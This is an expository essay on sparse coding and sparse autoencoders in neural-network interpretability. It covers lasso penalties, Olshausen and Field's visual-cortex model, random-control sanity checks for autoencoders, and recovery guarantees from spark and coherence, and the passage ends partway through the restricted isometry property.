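# Structured sparse coding and the interpretation of neural networks: which results carry over

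## Sparse coding, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding represents each data vector as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set, called a dictionary. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers developed it to compress and clean up signals, and neuroscientists adopted it as a model of vision. More recently, researchers studying the internals of artificial neural networks have applied it to the values a network computes between its input and output, mostly using sparse autoencoders. Earlier work in the other fields produced many theorems and negative results, but these rest on assumptions that network data may not meet.

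The basic model is

$$x \approx Dz .$$

Here $x$ is a data vector of $m$ numbers. The matrix $D$, the *dictionary*, has $m$ rows and $p$ columns, and each column is an *atom*. The *code* $z$ lists $p$ coefficients, one per atom, nearly all of them zero. The *support* is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. A dictionary with more atoms than the data has dimensions ($p > m$) is *overcomplete*, and then many codes reproduce the same data vector exactly.

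When $m = 2$ and the three atoms are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the vector $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ has the codes $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, and infinitely many in between. Sparse coding selects $(0, 0, 2)$, whose support is the third atom alone.

### Penalties and soft thresholding

The most direct measure of sparsity is the $\ell_0$ count, written $\|z\|_0$: the number of non-zero entries. It is 2 for the first code above and 1 for the second. Unfortunately, as Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, point out, finding the best code with a given count is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no fast method is known that always works. The usual substitute is the $\ell_1$ penalty $\|z\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values. It is 2.8 for the first code and 2 for the second, so here it picks the same winner. The standard objective trades it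 against reconstruction error:

$$\min_z \; \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Statisticians call this the lasso, and signal-processing engineers call it basis pursuit denoising. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of coefficient magnitude. Raising it usually makes the code sparser, though Mairal and colleagues show cases where a higher $\lambda$ gives a denser one.

A single number is enough to see why this penalty produces exact zeros. Let $\beta$ be the number to approximate, and minimise $\tfrac12(\beta - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$ with $\lambda = 1$. For $\beta = 3$ the best choice is $z = 2$, at a cost of $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$; keeping $z = 3$ costs 3, and $z = 0$ costs 4.5. For $\beta = 0.8$ the best choice is exactly zero, because a small step $\epsilon$ away from zero saves about $0.8\epsilon$ in error and costs $\epsilon$ in penalty. The general solution is

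$$z = \mathrm{sign}(\beta)\,\max(|\beta| - \lambda,\, 0),$$

an operation called *soft thresholding*. A squared penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} z^2$ would instead give $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.5 and 0.4 in the two cases and never zero unless $\beta$ is. Its pull fades as $z$ nears zero, while the pull of the $\ell_1$ penalty stays at $\lambda$ all the way down. The price is a bias: the 3 came back as a 2.

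When the atoms are orthonormal (at right angles and of length one), the full problem separates into $p$ such one-number problems, where $\beta_i$ is the inner product of atom $i$ with $x$. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary are never all at right angles, so their coefficients have to be computed jointly.

*Dictionary learning* sums the same objective over a data set and minimises it over both the codes and the dictionary. The length of the atoms must be capped, because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

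### Why a network might need an overcomplete dictionary

For a neural network, the data are *activation vectors*. An activation vector is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one input position, which in a language model is one token (a word or piece of a word). Each entry is often the output of one artificial neuron. Researchers hope that these vectors are built from *features*, which are directions or subspaces that the network uses to represent properties of its input.

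That hope rests on two separate hypotheses. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that each feature is a direction, and an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This justifies writing $x \approx Dz$. The *superposition* hypothesis is that there are more features than dimensions, which justifies making $D$ overcomplete.

If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this pigeonhole argument with three colours and two dimensions. More features can fit if their directions are allowed to overlap somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) recalls that a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The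 overlap causes *interference*, in which one active feature makes several others look slightly active. This matters little if features are rarely active at the same time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much sparsity helps when two features share one dimension. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores both. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second unless both features are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one input in ten thousand. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading of $h$ explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

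Training alone can produce such arrangements, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

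*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Researchers proposed it after observing that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie along two neurons, at right angles to each other, and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features are still at right angles and don't outnumber the dimensions.

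The evidence for linearity is better but also mixed. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image-recognition network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum closely matched the vector for a picture of both. The effect held over ten examples and did not appear in the raw pixels. However, language models represent the days of the week and the months on circles, which a single direction cannot describe. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems fair.

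### Neurons as data

Applying sparse coding to activations changes the role of the neurons. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 model of the visual cortex took patches of natural images as data, and its code represented the activity of neurons. In interpretability, the neurons' activity is the data $x$, and the code belongs to units that exist only in the analyst's tool. A neuroscientist can compare a model's atoms with recordings from real cells, but a code learned from a language model's activations can't be checked directly because nobody has a recording of the true $z$ behind them.

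Researchers used sparse coding this way before sparse autoencoders became popular. Klindt and colleagues trace the practice through a decade of work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. In a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues, for instance, people were asked to find the word that did not belong in a group built from one coordinate of an embedding. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time with the raw vectors and 71 per cent with sparse codes.

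### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activation vectors $x$ of a larger one. Each of its hidden units, called a *latent*, has its own encoder weights and its own atom.

1. The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation $a = W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A non-linear step sets most of these numbers to zero. In the original form this is a ReLU, so $z_i = \max(a_i, 0)$. In the *TopK* form the $k$ largest entries survive and the rest become zero. With $a = (2.1, -0.4, 0.3, 1.5)$, the ReLU gives $(2.1, 0, 0.3, 1.5)$ and TopK with $k = 2$ gives $(2.1, 0, 0, 1.5)$.
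3. The decoder rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}$. The columns of $D$ are the atoms.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss. For the ReLU form, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|D_i\|_2 ,$$

averaged over the data. The factor $\|D_i\|_2$, the length of atom $i$, blocks the trick of shrinking coefficients and stretching atoms.

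The loss uses an $\ell_1$ penalty because the $\ell_0$ count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The $\ell_1$ penalty has the same bias as soft thresholding, which makes active latents too small. TopK sets the number of active latents directly, so it needs no $\ell_1$ term and avoids this shrinkage, but it uses the same $k$ for simple and complicated inputs.

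Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations.

An SAE differs from classical sparse coding in step 1. The classical method solves a new optimisation problem for every $x$, whereas an SAE has an *amortised encoder*, a fixed function, learned once, that produces the code in a single pass. If coefficients may not be negative, soft thresholding becomes $\max(\beta - \lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$. A one-pass encoder can therefore solve the non-negative lasso exactly when the atoms are orthonormal, but generally not when they overlap. There is a separate theory of the resulting errors.

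The main reason to accept this is that, in the judgment of Barez and colleagues, solving for each code does not scale to modern language models. Shi and colleagues also credit an argument of principle to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who designed the gated SAE variant. A network's own layers read activations with a linear map and a simple non-linearity, so a code that takes an iterative solver to extract may hold information the network cannot use. This argument is plausible, but its proponents did not test it.

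Trained SAEs repeatedly show two faults. In *feature splitting*, one feature is spread over several latents, often more of them as the dictionary grows. For example, separate latents for investment banks and river banks may replace a single latent for "bank". In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may stay off for "short" while a latent for that word fires. The sparsity penalty can encourage absorption because it is lower for one active latent than for two.

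### Three questions that need separate answers

Claims that sparse coding "works" run together three different things.

In *code recovery*, the dictionary $D$ is known, and the question is whether a stated procedure finds the true code. It can fail to do so. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one coefficient is non-zero, and it is positive, a ReLU reading recovers it exactly. But the three atoms sum to zero, so the codes $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ produce the same data vector, and no procedure can tell them apart.

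An unknown dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering the atoms or flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficients. These two changes alone give $p! \times 2^p$ equivalent solutions for $p$ atoms.

*Success of training* is about whether the algorithm finds the right dictionary, which it may not do even if the data determine that dictionary uniquely. The dictionary-learning objective is convex in the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but not in both jointly, so training is generally not guaranteed to find the global minimum, as Mairal and colleagues explain.

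A two-dimensional example shows the difference between reconstructing the data, recovering the code and identifying the dictionary. Suppose the true atoms are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with coefficients that are never negative. If the dictionary is known, recovering the code is trivial because the code is the data vector. But if the two features always occur together and equally strongly, every data vector has the form $(t, t)$. The atoms $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ then reproduce all the data just as well, as does a single atom along the diagonal, so the dictionary cannot be identified from the data.

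If each feature instead occurs alone, at varying strengths, every data vector lies on one of the two axes. The true pair of atoms is then the only two-atom dictionary that gives every vector a code with one non-zero entry. A two-latent ReLU SAE trained on these data by plain gradient descent can still fail to find it. If the second latent starts with encoder weights $(-1, -1)$ and no bias, its pre-activation is negative on every input. Its output is therefore zero, as are the gradients for its encoder weights and its atom, so the latent never changes. The other latent has only one direction and cannot cover both axes.

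Latents that never fire also appear at scale. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest.

Good reconstruction does not answer any of the three questions. In the $(t, t)$ example, the wrong dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations rather than as the true features.

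### Structured sparsity

The $\ell_1$ penalty treats each coefficient separately, regardless of which atoms are active together. With $p$ atoms there are $2^p$ possible supports, and the penalty allows all of them. *Structured* sparsity adds a rule about which atoms may, or should, be active together. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (Bach, Mairal and colleagues, 2011) describes such rules as prior knowledge about the support that can be built in by changing the penalty.

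If four atoms form two groups, $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{3, 4\}$, the codes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ both have an $\ell_1$ penalty of 2. A group penalty instead sums the Euclidean norms of each group's coefficients. It is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the first code and 2 for the second, so it favours codes that stay inside one group. A stricter rule might put the four atoms in a chain and allow each atom after the first to be active only if the one before it is, which leaves 5 of the 16 possible supports. Other rules make some atoms less likely to be active when another is, or arrange atoms on a map where neighbours tend to be active together.

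Groups may also overlap. *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (Jenatton, Audibert and Bach, 2009) showed that the groups used to build the penalty determine which supports are allowed. One can also start with the desired supports and choose groups that enforce them, provided that the intersection of any two allowed supports is also allowed.

All this assumes that the structure is known in advance. In many of the applications that Bach and colleagues list, it is, because points in a brain scan have positions and stretches of a genome have an order. The latents of an SAE come in arbitrary order, with no positions or hierarchy. Anyone applying a structured penalty to their activations therefore has to guess the structure or learn it along with the atoms.

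## Olshausen and Field's model of the visual cortex

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each responds to a particular visual pattern, called its *receptive field*. Physiologists describe these patterns as localised (confined to a small part of the visual field), oriented (tilted at a preferred angle) and bandpass (limited to a range of spatial frequencies, which measure how finely light and dark alternate). Sparse coding became influential in neuroscience because it produced similar patterns from photographs alone.

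Several groups had already tried to do so with learning rules that perform principal components analysis (PCA), as Olshausen and Field (1996) recounted in the journal *Network*. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, using only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas an edge is a relation among many pixels at once. Most of the components it finds spread across the whole patch and don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell. The first few do look oriented, but Olshausen and Field noted in their main paper of the same year, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, that PCA produces identical-looking components from images with the same strength at each spatial frequency but scrambled phases. Scrambling the phases destroys the edges, so the orientation of those components can't come from edges in the photographs.

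### The 1996 experiment

The data were patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, and the dictionary had 192 atoms. Before cutting the patches, Olshausen and Field filtered the photographs. Most of the variance in natural images lies at low spatial frequencies, so a squared-error objective would mainly reward getting the coarse shading right. They multiplied the strength at each frequency $f$ by

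$$R(f) = f\, e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture}.$$

The factor $f$ evens out the variance across frequencies, which is called *whitening*. The exponential removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts.

The dictionary was about twice overcomplete relative to the number of independent dimensions in each patch, although it had only 192 atoms for 256 pixels. Filtering of this kind leaves only about 100 such dimensions in a patch of this size, according to Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009).

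In the notation used so far, the objective was

$$E = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i/\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ sets the cost of activity. Olshausen and Field tried $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$ for $S(u)$ and got similar atoms from each. The first choice gives the lasso objective, up to constants. The atoms they published came from the second. Under it, and with $\sigma = 1$, the code $(1, 1)$ costs $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while the equally long code $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ costs $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Because the slope of $\log(1+u^2)$ vanishes at zero, this penalty makes most coefficients small but, unlike the $\ell_1$ penalty, not exactly zero.

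Training alternated between the codes and the dictionary:

1. Starting from random atoms, take a patch and minimise $E$ over its code with the dictionary held fixed.
2. After every 100 patches, move each atom a small step along the average of $z_i\,(x - Dz)$. An atom thus shifts towards whatever the reconstruction missed on the patches where that atom was in use.
3. Adjust the lengths of the atoms so that all coefficients keep the same variance.

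The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. Nearly all its atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. On average, an atom responded to a range of spatial frequencies spanning 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling), compared with roughly 1.5 for simple cells. The atoms were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with a ratio of roughly 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar".

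An atom is what a unit adds to the reconstruction, whereas physiologists measure what makes a cell respond. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped each unit's response to single spots of light, and these receptive fields looked much like the atoms. The same distinction applies to SAEs, since a latent's encoder weights and its atom may point in different directions.

They also ran the algorithm on three artificial data sets built from known sparse components: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions, which are short striped patterns that fade out at the edges. In each case, training that started from random atoms recovered the components. This is evidence that training can succeed when the data satisfy the model's assumptions, as these data sets were built to do.

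With natural images, there were no known atoms to check the learned ones against, so Olshausen and Field measured how sparse the codes were. They used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. It was 20 with the learned atoms and 7 with the random atoms they started from. A Gaussian distribution would give zero, so the codes were already fairly sparse with random atoms. This is because the inference step pushes coefficients towards zero.

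### Inference as competition

Minimising $E$ over the code can be written as a process in which units influence one another. Up to constant factors, Olshausen and Field let each coefficient change at the rate

$$\dot z_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij} z_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma} S'(z_i/\sigma).$$

Here $b_i$ is the inner product of atom $i$ with the image, and $C_{ij}$ is the inner product of atoms $i$ and $j$. An active unit therefore suppresses other units in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with its own. Statisticians call this effect *explaining away*. Once one cause accounts for the data, there is less reason to invoke another.

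Christopher Rozell and colleagues turned this into a more explicit circuit in 2008, the *locally competitive algorithm*. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$, but it sends out a signal $z_i$ only when the state passes a threshold. With $\tau$ setting the speed,

$$\tau \dot u_i = b_i - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij} z_j ,$$

and for the $\ell_1$ penalty, $z_i$ is the soft-thresholded $u_i$. Units below threshold inhibit nobody.

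In the earlier example with atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and data vector $(1.2, 1.6)$, the inputs $b$ are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the third unit settles at $z_3 = 1.9$. It inhibits the first by $0.6 \times 1.9 = 1.14$ and the second by $0.8 \times 1.9 = 1.52$, leaving them with states of 0.06 and 0.08. Both are below threshold, so the code is $(0, 0, 1.9)$. Without this competition, each unit would threshold its own input and the code would be $(1.1, 1.5, 1.9)$, with all three active.

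A ReLU SAE has no connections between latents. If its encoder weights equalled its atoms, it would give that second, crowded answer, but training can produce better encoder weights.

The model also predicts that cells won't respond purely linearly to an image, because units compete and each unit's response depends on which other atoms fit the image. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field proposed this as an explanation for the weak non-linearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells.

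### From cell-like atoms to a sparse cortex

The 1996 paper argued that sparsity and faithful reconstruction are *sufficient* to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. The bolder claim, that the visual cortex uses a sparse code, needs a longer argument:

1. Simple cells have localised, oriented, bandpass receptive fields.
2. Sparse coding of natural images yields atoms with those properties.
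3. Other plausible procedures would not yield them.
4. Activity in the cortex behaves as the activity of a sparse coding system should.
5. Therefore the cortex represents images with a sparse code.

The claim that other procedures would fail is much weaker than the physiology or the experimental result, which few would dispute. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied *independent component analysis* (ICA) to natural scenes in 1997 and also obtained edge filters. ICA looks for linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that standard ICA has no separate term for noise and cannot have more atoms than the data has dimensions.

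Olshausen and colleagues note that ICA and sparse coding are formally equivalent when the reconstruction is exact and there are no more atoms than pixels, so ICA's success is weak evidence against sparsity as the goal. It is much better evidence against inferring a mechanism from the atoms. With a square, invertible dictionary, the code is $D^{-1}x$, a fixed linear function with no competition, yet the atoms still look like simple cells.

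The results also depend on the analyst's choice of whitening and penalty. Whitening determines which errors the model is trained to reduce. It has a physiological justification for vision, since whitened pixels roughly approximate the signal that V1 receives from earlier stages. When an SAE is trained with plain squared error, the loss gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the network uses them. The three smooth or $\ell_1$-like penalties tested in 1996 gave similar atoms, but Olshausen and colleagues cite work by Rehn and Sommer in which a harder form of sparsity produced a more varied set that better matched the diversity of real cells.

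#### Recordings from ferrets and rats

Recordings can directly test the remaining premise, which is about activity. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser derived two predictions from a sparse coding model with 48 units. Activity in the model became sparser during learning, and less sparse when they weakened the connections through which units compete.

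They then recorded from the V1 of 15 ferrets watching a film, at ages from about 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, in adulthood. Activity became *less* sparse with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. Neurons also became more dependent on one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that V1 removes redundancy.

To test the other prediction, they used the anaesthetic isoflurane, which at low doses disrupts connections within the cortex while leaving its input mostly intact. If those connections enforce sparsity, anaesthesia should make activity denser, but in three adult rats activity became sparser. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the sparse activity other laboratories had reported was probably a side effect of selective neurons, or of anaesthesia, rather than something the cortex optimises.

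In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) answered the ferret result by running Olshausen and Field's program and changing only the size of the random starting atoms. Sparseness rose during training when these atoms were large and fell when they were small. Small atoms need large coefficients to reconstruct anything, and the penalty then turns many units off. As the atoms grow towards their final length, more units become active. In both cases the model ends up at the same sparseness, which is set by its parameters.

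Zylberberg and DeWeese found the same in their own spiking model, which holds each neuron's long-run firing rate near a target. They compared its receptive fields with those of 250 macaque cells, allowing for shifts, rotations and changes in size. The fit was equally good whether sparseness had risen or fallen during training.

Given this reply, the ferret result does not refute the theory. A rise in sparseness would not have supported it either, because the trend depends so heavily on the starting point. The anaesthesia result is harder to explain away, and Zylberberg and DeWeese grant that it may pose a further challenge. But it comes from only 39 recording sites in three rats and relies on an indirect assumption about what isoflurane does. On balance, sparse coding remains a good account of the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields, but those shapes provide little evidence about how the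 cortex computes.

### The atoms change with the size of the dictionary

The early dictionaries were at most about twice overcomplete. Olshausen and colleagues later trained much larger ones on 16 × 16 patches. With 100 atoms, one per effective dimension, they got the familiar Gabor-like atoms, which clustered around a single typical shape. They then made the dictionary 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, with 10, 5 or 1 per cent of coefficients active.

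The single cluster broke up as either the dictionary's size or the sparsity increased. When the dictionary was ten times overcomplete and 1 per cent of its atoms were active, the 1,024 atoms fell into three families: long ridges, round blobs with no orientation, and gratings. Olshausen's follow-up, *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (2013), confirmed that new kinds of atom appear as the overcompleteness ratio approaches ten. The larger dictionaries described images just as accurately with a lower $\ell_1$ norm, but were only modestly better at removing noise from images.

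The blobs appeared because the dictionary was larger, not because the images had changed. Ridge atoms suit long edges, and Olshausen and colleagues suggest that blob atoms represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines, which a smaller dictionary has to build from Gabor-like atoms. Which structures get their own atom thus depends on how many atoms there are and how heavily the penalty discourages combining them. Dictionary size also affects what a unit's activity means. A blob unit may stay inactive on an edge that overlaps strongly with its atom because a ridge unit describes that edge better, so inactivity does not mean that the blob unit's pattern is absent.

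Feature splitting in SAEs looks similar, though its theory involves more. Neither dictionary of image patches is false, but the same images yield blobs and gratings as well as edges, which weakens the inference that V1 contains edge detectors because images are made of edges.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Olshausen and Field said that their result should not surprise anyone, because it "simply reflects" the localised, oriented structures in natural images. This suited their theory that the cortex adapts to images. It is a difficulty for interpretability research, which aims to learn what a network has computed, because interpretable latents might instead reflect the text given to the network.

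Scrambling the phases of photographs showed which properties of principal components owed nothing to edges. The equivalent for a language model is to scramble its weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs, mostly with $k = 32$, on several versions of each model:

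- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token on entry;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for each token, so that a word had no consistent vector.

To score the latents, a second language model wrote an explanation of each one from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, latents from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally well, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues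 on a one-layer model.

A randomised transformer has learned nothing, but it still has structure. Each word enters as its own fixed vector, and random layers may largely preserve that pattern. A latent that responds to one word is easy to find and easy to explain. Heap and colleagues offer this as one hypothesis. Another is that random layers add sparse structure of their own, and they don't choose between the two. Under either hypothesis, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, and the mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

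The networks did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured as an entropy. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there track something more abstract than individual words. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. High entropy alone is weak evidence, since the noise control had it throughout, but it is informative together with a good explanation score.

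The control may also give different results for other data. Heap and colleagues cite work on models of chess games in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input the way a rare word is.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one control, they fixed the atoms at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. A third, "soft-frozen" control let each atom move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Most of the tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle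 layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

These controls came close to full training on every standard test:

| Test | Controls | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Random atoms also did well in Olshausen and Field's 1996 work, where inference alone made their codes fairly sparse. With 32 atoms per dimension, an encoder that learns when to use each one has many to choose from, so it can score decently even if the atoms don't match anything in the network.

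The soft-frozen control is less random than its name suggests. An atom at the limit can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $r$ is its starting direction and $u$ can be any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its cosine with $u$ is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Such an atom can carry a good deal of learned content, so the control's high scores are less damaging than those of the fully frozen versions.

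Korznikov and colleagues chose this control because they had noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early, while its atoms are still near their random starting points. Olshausen and Field's atoms also started at random but became recognisable edges. If SAE atoms stay near their starting points, part of an analyst's interpretation of them depends on the random seed.

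## Recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known

An analyst who knew the true atoms would still have to work out which of them produced a given data vector. Signal-processing theorists answered much of this question in the early 2000s. Their theorems give conditions under which only one sparse code fits the data and a fast procedure finds it. The simplest theorems assume that the atoms reproduce the data exactly, so that $x = Dz$.

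### Spark and coherence

The *spark* of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) uses it to state the basic uniqueness theorem. If a code reproduces $x$ with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$ non-zero entries, every other code that reproduces $x$ has more non-zero entries.

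To prove this, suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ both reproduce $x$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the atoms corresponding to the non-zero entries of $z - z'$ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least $\mathrm{spark}(D)$ of them. The two codes together therefore have at least $\mathrm{spark}(D)$ non-zero entries, so if $z$ has fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$, then $z'$ has more than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$.

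The atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are dependent. A code with one active atom is therefore always the sparsest. This guarantee fails for codes with two active atoms, because $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ both give $x = (1, 1)$.

In $m$ dimensions the spark can be as high as $m + 1$, and a dictionary of random Gaussian numbers reaches that value with probability one. With such a dictionary in 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 active atoms would be unique. But computing a dictionary's spark means searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. Knowing that a code is unique also doesn't provide a way to find it.

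*Coherence*, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, so it only requires comparing pairs. If a code with $k$ active atoms reproduces $x$ and

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then it is the unique sparsest code, and two practical procedures find it exactly. *Basis pursuit* picks the code with the lowest $\ell_1$ norm among those that reproduce $x$. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* builds the code one atom at a time. It adds the atom that best matches what is still unexplained, refits all the coefficients chosen so far, and repeats. Donoho and Elad, and Gribonval and Nielsen, proved the result for basis pursuit. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, gave a single sufficient condition that covers both procedures.

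The formula comes from bounding the worst-case interference between atoms. Suppose the atoms have length one, and let $z_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of atom 1 with $x$ has size at least $|z_1|(1 - (k-1)\mu)$, since each of the other $k-1$ active atoms can cancel at most $|z_1|\mu$ of it. For an inactive atom, the inner product with $x$ has size at most $|z_1| k \mu$. Matching pursuit is guaranteed to start with an active atom if the first bound exceeds the second, which rearranges to the condition above. The same argument applies to each later step.

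Real data are noisy. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that if the code is sparse enough and the atoms are incoherent enough, a small error in the data causes only a limited error in the recovered code.

### The guarantee at the size of an autoencoder

Coherence cannot be made as small as one likes. For $p$ atoms in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound says that

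$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{p - m}{m(p-1)}} .$$

With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least about 0.033, and the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. A typical SAE of that size has about 40 active. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. It averaged 36 active latents, but even with the best possible dictionary of that size, the guarantee would cover at most 14.

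Even 15 is optimistic, because that figure is for atoms spread out as evenly as geometry allows. If 4,096 atoms point in random directions, the largest of their 8.4 million pairwise cosines is about 0.19, and the guarantee falls to about three atoms.

Recovery may still succeed at 40, because the theorem has to hold for the worst possible combination of atoms and signs, and $\mu$ depends only on the most correlated pair of atoms in the dictionary. But coherence can't be used to justify reading an SAE's code as the true one.

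### The restricted isometry property

Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao replaced pairs of atoms with small sets of atoms. In Candes and Tao (2004), *Decoding by Linear Programming*, the constant $\delta_S$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1 - \delta_S)\|c\|_2^2 \le \|D_T c\|_2^2 \le (1 + \delta_S)\|c\|_2^2$$

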